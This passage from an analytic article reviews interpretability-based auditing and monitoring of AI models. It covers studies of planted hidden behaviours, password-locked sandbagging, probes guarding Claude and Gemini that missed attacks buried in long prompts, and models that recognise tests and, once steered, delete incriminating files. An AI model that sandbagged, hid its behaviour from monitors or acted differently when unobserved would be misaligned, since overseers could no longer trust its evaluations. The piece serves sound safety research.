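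The comparison between black-box and white-box tools isn't quite even. About 23 points of text completion's success come from automation, since the technique was no better than plain chat when the agent had to use it unaided. In the automated version, another language model writes 20 or 100 prompts, which the agent can direct with a hint, and the tool returns all the replies. This work doesn't count toward the agent's token limit. By contrast, the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools returned readings from 50 fixed, general prompts, and the agent couldn't point them at a topic it suspected. To find out whether access to activations is worth less than good prompting, the researchers would have to read activations on the same automatically written prompts.

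They had also tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training against confession, so some of the white-box tools' gains on models with that training may come from tuning. The black-box tools could have benefited in the same way. The paper's main example of a useful SAE comes from one of these 12 models, whose responses were sceptical of laws on AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and 8 of 16 with SAE features. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two automated black-box tools.

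AuditBench measures only sensitivity, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the scoring does not penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses. If a company used the same procedure on a model with no hidden fault, the agent would report ten faults that do not exist.

### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

To choose settings for their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues first judged the outputs without running the agent. In one test, a language model read all of a tool's outputs at once and guessed the behaviour. In another, a language model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

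Agents often leave a good tool unused or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered unautomated text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often started the reply with words the model would probably have chosen anyway, which reveals nothing.

Unreliable outputs can also draw the agent away from methods that work. A model under honesty steering often falsely confesses to misbehaviour, and the agent then spends its time investigating the confession. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat. They found the model's habit of deferring to users more often (in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat), but found its concern for animal welfare less often (in 37, compared with 60).

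The third cause is that the right hypothesis can be hard to infer from the evidence. One planted behaviour was to write code that works only on the test cases it will face. This model's SAE features had labels about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knows the answer can see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the behaviour. A judge who knows the answer will therefore overrate a tool's usefulness to an auditor who doesn't.

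The researchers could separate these causes by giving the agent a tool's readings from a different model as a control. If honesty steering lowers success just as much with confessions from the wrong model, the harm comes from distraction. If SAE features from the wrong model still raise success, the agent benefits from a list of topics to ask about rather than from anything in the activations.

A more capable agent might also close part of the gap, and the researchers expect tool design to matter less as agents improve. But a tool that gives a useful hint to a weak auditor may provide no new information to a strong one, so a company should run the test with the auditor it intends to use.

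### Games with human investigators

Before AuditBench, researchers ran auditing games in which one group planted a behavior in a model and another group, not told what it was, tried to find it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams in a 2025 game by Marks and others found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a harder game, in which auditors could also make the mistake of flagging a model in which nothing had been planted.

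*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about detecting models that hide their abilities. A red team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, their scores rose by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, which proved that they had the ability. The other three were decoys that performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models without the passwords.

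In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes meant to detect deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three decoys as underperformers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two correctly. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or fewer right 19% of the time, and two or fewer right half the time. Five models are too few to show that the team did worse than guessing, but there is no sign that it did better.

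The probes had a mixed record. They correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tests, and Taylor and colleagues found them much more effective there than black-box methods. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team had trouble deciding how far to trust them. The probes would have looked considerably better if all five models had been underperformers, as in a test without decoys.

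Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes raised the decoys' scores too, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. A company that only needs to know how capable its model is could use this training without first settling that question.

The game can't show how much the probes contributed, because no second team worked on the same models without them. The second phase doesn't provide that comparison either, since the team had already spent 160 hours on these models. Human games are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answers can't audit the same models again, while an AI agent can start afresh 16 times.

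### When white-box tools help

White-box tools did help in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a study that controlled what a model reveals about itself. The researchers trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each case has ten named fields, and the rule uses one to four of them. In one scenario, a model might violate a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high.

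Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation that names unrelated fields, and some learned no explanation. An auditing agent saw a model's decisions on ten randomly chosen cases, sometimes with one tool's output for the same cases. It then had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cases.

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was false or missing, the best white-box tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, or roughly three or four more correct predictions out of 90. These tools calculate how much a small change to each field would move the output margin. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing (which maps the steps of a computation inside the model) gave no reliable benefit.

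Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools measure. Most of the readings mainly reflected which fields the text contained and their values, not whether the decision depended on them. The tools based on changes in the margin come closer to showing whether it did.

They also derived a limit on the benefit an ideal auditor could get. If *I* is the information that a tool's output adds about the model's decision, measured in nats (units of about 1.44 bits) and counting only what the auditor couldn't already learn from the transcript, the model's explanation and the new case, then

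gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2).

A tool that adds no information can't help an ideal auditor, who needs at least 0.005 nats (2 × 0.05²) of new information to gain 5 percentage points. A real auditor can still benefit from such a tool, for example one that sorts the transcript into a clearer order. Better results from a real auditor therefore don't prove that the tool found something only the activations contain.

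The white-box tools also helped partly because the rules of the test didn't let the agent choose its ten cases. An auditor who can choose cases can change one field at a time and see whether the decision changes, which gives much the same information without access to the model's internals. This takes an extra query for each field, while the white-box tools cover all ten fields at once, so the tools should be most useful when queries are expensive or limited. A follow-up test could count how many extra queries, chosen by the auditor, produce the same gain of 3 to 5 points.

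Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical questions. The models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent saw ten biased answers and then had 15 turns to investigate, and each white-box reading took two turns. A language model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

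All three white-box tools helped on the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the score by 0.21 on the age bias. Across the 163 audited models, the rate at which models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.79 with success in black-box auditing.

The four studies gave their auditors quite different tasks, which makes it hard to pool their results.

| Study | Auditor | Task | Budget | White-box result |
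|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Name a behaviour in ten guesses | 25,000 tokens | Helps on one training type |
| Taylor and colleagues | Three or four people | Separate underperformers from decoys | 160, then 80 person-hours | Right on one model, misled by decoys |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5.1, with GPT-4.1 applying its rule | Predict new decisions | Ten random cases | Up to 5 points if explanations fail |
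| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Describe a bias | 15 turns | Depends on the bias |

### Planted behaviours as a yardstick

All of these results involve faults that researchers planted. The main worry is that planted faults are easier to see inside a model than faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a model to keep a secret word, and an auditor could find the word by looking for concepts that were active just before the model's reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation.

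The training method also affects how easily interpretability tools can read a behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 61 models, made with seven methods, that show their planted behaviours to a similar degree. The tools' success depended strongly on the method, and models built more realistically were often harder to read. A developer who tests a tool on only one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be measuring a property of the training method.

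Planting a behaviour can damage the model in other ways. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had released without training in explanation. The models' conversational ability had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and a language model could easily distinguish their written reasoning from the original's. One model gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. This damage makes black-box methods look worse than they would on a normal model. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with a gentler method, which taught them to prefer one answer to another instead of copying a target answer. The logit lens recovered the hidden rules better on the models whose general abilities improved most.

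Damage doesn't always bias a test in the same direction, though. Internal readings showed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more conversational ability. So a researcher can't correct for the damage by assuming that an intact model would be easier, or harder, to audit.

Mistakes in the training data can also give a model behaviour that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them the test model had continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. They traced this to the data for the stronger training against confession, where an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the model's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst model, the share of replies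 with this behaviour fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Before the correction, an auditor who correctly reported the behaviour would still have lost the game.

Planted behaviours let researchers test a tool against a known answer. Zhong and colleagues know exactly which fields each rule uses, so they can check whether a tool found the right ones. They accept that the rules are artificial but argue that failures are informative, because a tool that struggles in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder, real one.

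This argument works only if the planted behaviour is easier to find than a natural one, which isn't always true. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed the same strategy on its own might write its plan down, where an auditor could read it. It might also resist investigation in ways that a password-controlled model doesn't. Researchers who plant behaviours can at least vary the method, include models without any planted behaviour, and check that each model's other abilities are intact.

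### Behaviours nobody planted

Known answers can come from experiments on behaviour that models already have, as well as from planted behaviours. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) run a model on prompts taken mostly from real conversations, have an AI agent pick out surprising replies, and then edit the prompts to find out what causes those replies.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. The model had evidently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

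Each experiment provides a question with a known answer: will a given edit change the behaviour? The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. The investigating agent had thought the failed edits were worth trying, so the right answer usually wasn't obvious.

They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of such edits from the transcript, either alone or with up to five calls to a white-box tool. None of the three tools (activation oracles, SAE features, and an autoencoder that describes activations in ordinary language) improved its predictions on either of two target models. The result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions, and after another AI agent spent a night looking for better prompts and settings. Several of the researchers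 had helped invent the activation oracles and the autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The tools' outputs influenced the predictions, but the cases where they helped and the cases where they misled cancelled out. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

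Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why similar tools had worked in auditing games. A planted secret shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, so the auditor only has to notice it. In the code example, the auditor can already see the names "max" and "min" in the prompt but needs to know that they caused the mistake. Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that tools that only described the input didn't help with planted rules.

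The test covers only causes that someone can change in the prompt. Anyone who can edit the prompt and run the model again can answer these questions directly, without a tool. The test also excludes steering and activation patching, because such interventions come close to running the experiment. Companies most want help with questions that can't be checked by editing the prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised that it was being tested. The result is evidence against relying on these tools for such questions, but it doesn't rule out that they work better there.

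Some researchers say that interpretability tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at deciding between them, and a prediction test wouldn't reveal that benefit. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Claude Opus could guess each of the four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools provide this benefit, but they suggest a baseline. Before crediting a tool with a hypothesis, an auditor can ask a language model for its ten best guesses at the cause and check whether the hypothesis is among them.

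Whether an explanation helps or misleads can depend on the reader's ability. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Human users

Unlike auditors, people who use a model at work usually have a decision to make and little time. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis is based on clinically relevant features and has little use for a list of pixels.

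Hardly anyone has tested whether steering helps such users make better decisions. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) found only two earlier studies that measured users' responses to steering. In the larger study, 190 participants rated texts that a model wrote while researchers steered it towards an emotion. Participants noticed the emotion, and very strong steering made the texts less coherent, but the study didn't test whether anybody made a better decision.

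Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they corrected errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. In the first task, words written on an image led the model to misclassify it. In the second, the model predicted a lower-status job when the person in the picture was a woman. Participants first saw a ranked list of the SAE features behind each prediction. They then got sliders to remove a feature or double its strength, and saw how the prediction changed.

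All eight participants corrected both errors. All eight had recognised the gender bias, and seven had recognised the problem with the written words. The remaining participant fixed the written-word error on the fourth attempt by moving sliders, without having identified the problem or the feature responsible. Correcting a prediction in this way therefore does not prove that a person has understood the error.

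The perfect success rate can't show how useful the sliders are, because the tool displayed the right answer and the cause of each error was easy to see in the picture. The study also had no group without sliders. All participants studied the list before getting the sliders, and they did the tasks in the same order. They needed 2.1 attempts on average for the first task and 1.5 for the second, which could reflect practice or an easier task. The study didn't measure how the changes affected other images, and three participants noted that fixing one prediction doesn't mean the fix will work elsewhere.

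Interviews are better at showing how people use a tool and what they misunderstand. In interviews by Labarta and colleagues, only one participant understood what the sliders did, and four thought they were adjusting the model's weights. Seven mainly tried to remove suspicious features, and only two tried to strengthen helpful ones. The researchers suspect that the display encouraged this by ranking features by their contribution to the wrong answer. Some participants had at first trusted explanations because they sounded plausible, but after using the sliders, six based their trust on how the model had responded. A designer could use these findings to improve the tool before paying for a controlled trial.

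Such a trial should report separately what people do when the tool is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the coding company's reviewers judge 70% of reports correctly without the probe. With it, they judge 85% correctly when the probe is right but only 40% when it is wrong, because they trust it too much. If the probe is right on 90% of reports, the reviewers' accuracy rises to 80.5% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 40%). After an update to the agent, the probe may be right on only 60% of reports. The reviewers' accuracy then drops to 67%, below the 70% they reach without the probe. In this example, the probe improves their accuracy only if it is right on more than two thirds of reports.

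A good tool is rarely wrong, so a random sample of reports may contain too few of its mistakes to measure the 40%. The company can add reports on which it knows the probe fails, then weight the two accuracies by how often the probe is right in real use. It shouldn't tell reviewers which reports it added, and reviewers should work at their normal pace, because with more time they would catch mistakes they normally accept.

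## Carrying a result over to a deployed model

A trial like the one with the coding company's reviewers gives a result for one version of the agent and one collection of reports. In use, the agent changes with every update, and the reports change with the customers. The company can carry the result over in five steps:

1. Repeat the test on the exact model and prompts that customers use.
2. Run the tool silently on live traffic, so that it records scores but nobody acts on them.
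3. Have people review a random sample of the cases the tool left unflagged, as well as those it flagged.
4. Switch the tool on for a random half of the cases and compare the outcomes.
5. Test again after each update to the model.

The real prompts matter because text placed before a message changes the activations a probe receives. A hospital, for example, may put two pages of instructions before every patient message. This change can make a fitted threshold less accurate, as in the logic study by Villuri and colleagues.

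A silent run, often called a shadow deployment, measures how much traffic the tool flags and what it costs, without risk to users. Steering is harder to test this way. The hospital would have to generate a second, steered reply to every message and keep it from the patient, and it still wouldn't learn how the conversation would have continued after the steered reply.

### When real cases are rare

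Suppose an AI company has a probe that flags 90% of the conversations in which someone seeks help with an attack and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a test with 1,000 conversations of each kind, it would raise 900 correct flags and one false alarm.

Suppose that one live conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A million conversations then include 100 harmful ones, of which the probe flags 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 1,090 flags are correct. Catching every harmful conversation would raise this share only to 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15%.

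The company could have a larger language model check each flagged conversation. Suppose this model confirms 95% of the harmful conversations it reads and wrongly confirms 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones. About 86 correct flags and 50 false alarms remain, so 63% of the remaining flags are correct. But the system catches fewer harmful conversations than the probe did alone, because the second model rejects some correct flags and can't add new ones.

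The company can miss fewer harmful conversations by lowering the probe's threshold, which sends more conversations to the second model. In the last row of this table, the probe flags 98% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones for the second model to read.

| | Read by the second model | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
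| Probe, then second model | 1,090 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Lower threshold, then second model | About 50,000 | 93 | 100 | 48% |

The company can't predict these false alarms from the second model's record on ordinary traffic, because conversations that mislead the probe are probably harder than average. For this reason, the example assumes 50 false alarms among the probe's 1,000, rather than the one expected if the second model wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The company has to measure the second model on conversations the probe has flagged.

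### Cases that nobody reviewed

The calculation above assumes that the probe has 90% sensitivity, which the company can't check by reviewing flagged conversations alone. Reviewers who read all 1,090 flagged conversations would find about 90 harmful ones. They would find the same number if the traffic contained 900 harmful conversations and the probe caught only one in ten. To estimate sensitivity, reviewers also have to look for harmful conversations in the unflagged traffic.

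This takes a lot of reviewing because harmful conversations are rare. In the example, ten are hidden among nearly 999,000 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of including none of them. When reviewers find nothing in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper confidence limit). For 10,000 cases, that allows up to 300 missed conversations per million, so the probe's sensitivity could be as low as 23% (90 out of 390). Reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful to show that the probe catches at least half of the harmful ones.

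Reviewers can find near misses more efficiently by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold. If they read one in five of those, each harmful conversation they find counts as five when they estimate the total. They still need to sample low-scoring conversations, because a probe may give its lowest scores to a kind of harm that was missing from its training data.

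A second detector provides another way to estimate the probe's sensitivity. Suppose reviewers run a text classifier on the same traffic, check what it flags, and find 80 harmful conversations, 72 of which the probe had also flagged. The probe's estimated sensitivity is then 90%. This estimate is too high if both detectors tend to miss the same conversations, so the second detector should work as differently from the probe as possible.

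The coding company's task is much easier because its server logs record which tests ran, so it can check unflagged reports automatically, and because one report in 100 is false rather than one in 10,000.

### Switching the tool on, and updating the model

A silent run can't show how people will react to the alarms. Reviewers may start to ignore them, and users may rephrase blocked requests. To measure the effect on outcomes, the company can switch the tool on for a random half of cases. If the same user can try again, it should randomise by account instead. If leaving half the users without protection is unacceptable, the company can give everyone the existing monitor and add the probe for half.

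Suppose the coding company randomly splits 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them false, into two equal groups. Its existing check catches 300 of the 500 false reports in one group, and the check plus the probe catches 350 of the 500 in the other. Chance typically shifts the difference between the two rates by about 3 points, so a gain of 10 points is clear evidence that the probe helps. If only one report in 10,000 were false, each group would contain about five false reports, too few to tell whether the probe helps. For harms that rare, a company may have to rely on known cases that it adds to the traffic, which may be easier to catch than real ones.

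The live flag rate does not reliably show whether a model update has made a probe worse. If an update halved the sensitivity of the probe in the rare-event example, from 90% to 45%, flags would fall only from 1,090 to 1,045 per million, which could easily be chance. The company therefore needs a fixed set of labelled cases to run through every new version before release, and it has to replace old cases as usage changes.

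### Probes in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published accounts of probes they built for their products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores Claude's activations as the model writes, and the system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single high score doesn't stop a harmless reply. When the smoothed score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The system then uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to stop the reply.

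Anthropic ran this system silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. The researchers compared the system with three others that read only text.

| System | Computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
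| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Almost all the reduction in compute relative to the text-only cascade comes from replacing its first stage, a small text classifier, with the probe. The small classifier used about 77% of that cascade's compute. The larger classifier used the remaining 6.4 units while reading about 10% of the traffic. Had it read 5.5%, it would have used about 3.5 units, which is the total for the system with the probe. The probe adds almost no compute because Claude has already computed the activations.

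The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which described Anthropic's first text-only system. The earlier figure came from 5,000 live conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. In the newer comparison, two of the text-only systems refused less traffic than the system with the probe. The systems protected different models, whose users may have asked different things, but the figures provide no evidence that the probe reduced false alarms.

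The probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier, and beat a text classifier about a third as large, on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain weapons information. Thresholds were set to give all three the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's errors also overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller text classifier's did, which makes a probe a fairly good second detector for estimating what a text classifier misses. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, which favours the combinations, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

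They also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. An overall flag rate hides this difference, because scientists make up a small part of the traffic. A company should report false alarms separately for the groups most likely to suffer them.

Thresholds set on test data produced lower refusal rates on live traffic. The researchers set both single-stage text systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

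None of these figures gives the sensitivity on live traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, a million exchanges would include 100 harmful ones, so at most 100 of the 500 flags could be right. The same flag rate would be consistent with the system catching 95 of the harmful exchanges or only 20.

### A probe that failed on long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same text. All the test sets differed in some way from the training data. The "windowed probe" below is the one they selected for further study.

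| | Linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

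The linear probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. In a 1,000-token prompt, a 100-token request brings the average to 0.1, just above a threshold of zero. In a 900,000-token prompt, a typical length for the long prompts in this test, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request. Testing the probe only on short prompts would not have revealed this failure.

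The windowed probe instead uses the highest average within any ten neighbouring tokens, so a short request can still stand out. But a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. One related design missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. A probe trained directly on long prompts also solved the problem, missing 1.3% of attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

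At one attack per 10,000 prompts, the windowed probe would catch about 91 attacks per million prompts and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so it also needs a second stage. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, and a cheaper setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. For rare harms, a company might prefer to have the second model check the highest scores too, since false alarms there would otherwise go unchecked.

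The researchers chose thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. If only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting still treats a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because harmless prompts are about 10,000 times as common as attacks.

Google DeepMind says these findings informed the probes it has since deployed in Gemini. But the error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how many attacks the deployed probes have stopped. The two companies' results are strong evidence that probes can cut the cost of monitoring, but much weaker evidence that they catch harm a text classifier of the same quality would miss.

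### Models that recognise tests

Monitoring live traffic shows how a model behaves in use, but developers also want to know this before release. The most serious objection to relying on behavioural tests is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Researchers call a model's belief that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", even when the belief is wrong. Anthropic withheld full results from three families of test scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said that it was being tested. Willison, a blogger on AI, quotes this explanation from the model's system card, the developer's published report on its tests of the model.

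Excluding replies that mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to measure the effect of this unstated recognition, using 100 invented scenarios in which the model, acting as an agent, could do wrong, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model took no harmful action in any of them, and in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

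They then steered against 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

| Condition | Harmful actions in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0 |
| Steering against test-related directions | Mostly 0 to 5, at most 8 or 9 |
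| Steering along ten random SAE features | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the earlier model, no steering | About 11 |

All 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test. The random features reduced this less and produced no harmful actions, so the results don't come from just any disturbance of that size. But the researchers gave the random features the same magnitude as the other SAE features. The four directions from prompt pairs had different magnitudes, so the control is weaker evidence about them.

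The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the number of harmful actions from none to one or a few, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the model took no harmful actions with or without steering. Automated audits over several turns found that steering with some directions increased harmful behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions. The strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features.

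Anthropic gives several reasons for caution. The researchers chose steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled replies. Steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when the unsteered model misbehaves. A direction might also combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, so that removing it weakens both. In 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of the model, the features only weakly predicted which of the replies that didn't mention a test would be harmful.

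The 8% or 9% is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real situations like these. Nobody deploys the steered model, and steering may remove too much or too little of the recognition. The experiment does show that the perfect score on those 100 scenarios was fragile, which nobody could have learned from the score alone.

### What later system cards found

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the steering with automated audits and with tests of deception, sycophancy, biology knowledge and other areas. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the result as "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in realistic conditions than in tests. Or checking whether a request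 is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would run the same check on real requests.

Zvi remarks that it shouldn't be hard to find out which reading is right. One way is to measure the test-related directions on real misuse attempts from live traffic. If they are as active there as in the tests, the second reading gains support, and suppressing them removes a protection that also applies to real users. If they are active only in tests, the first reading is more likely. Zvi also reports that steering reduced how much the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced the recognition it left unwritten. A small change in behaviour could therefore mean that most of the recognition remained.

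The pattern was similar for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in its 2026 system card as its most capable model to date. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of that card, reports that steering increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. It adds that the steered model still misbehaved less than two earlier models did without steering. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

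These experiments all come from the company that builds the models. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside critique, argues that such cards underestimate evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the evaluator models belong to the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some conclusions are more confident than the methods allow, not that the model is unsafe.

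Developers can also make the tests more realistic. When Claude Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than its recent predecessors did, Anthropic turned to pilot use inside the company and to test environments that it believed the model couldn't tell from real use, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*. This doesn't require steering the model, but the developer has to know that the model can't tell the difference. One way to check is to measure evaluation awareness from the model's internals.

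### The case for internal evidence

Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping aims its developers don't want. Their concern can be laid out as an argument with five premises:

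1. Developers need to know how a model will behave in use, including in situations too dangerous to wait for.
2. A test tells them this only if the model would behave the same way in use.
3. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in use.
4. If it behaves perfectly in every test, its results look the same as those of a model that is safe everywhere.
5. Something inside the two models differs, and a tool can read it.

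If all five are true, internal evidence matters most exactly where behaviour is uninformative.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gives some support to the third premise. The fourth is true of tests but not of all behaviour, since developers can also watch limited real use and build more realistic tests. These measures help less with a first attempt at something catastrophic.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which has the least support. Two models that will behave differently must differ in their weights, but their activations during a test may look alike. A model that misbehaves only after receiving a password may compute nothing unusual until then. Even if the activations differ, a researcher has to know which difference to look for.

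The main reply is that a tool must first be shown to work on models whose behaviour people already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers know how such models should behave outside a test, so they can check whether suppressing evaluation awareness brings out that behaviour. If it did so in nine of ten models, the same method's failure to change an unfamiliar model's behaviour would be some evidence that the model acts the same way outside tests.

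Planted behaviours may differ from natural ones, as a defender of internal evidence can point out, so results from this validation may not carry over to a deployed model either. Skipping validation would leave that problem in place and remove the only measurement anyone has.

Developers can still act on a positive reading from an imperfect tool, because they can look for the behaviour it suggests. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers noticed that features for fake content had grown more active during training. They tested this clue against the model's behaviour by suppressing those features and counting harmful actions.

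Internal readings may also add detail about misbehaviour that people have already observed. According to *Section 4a*, another outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, researchers regularly found internal signs of concealment and rule-breaking during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed none. To use those signs to detect forbidden actions, a developer would also need to know how often they appear during permitted ones.

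### What a clean result is worth

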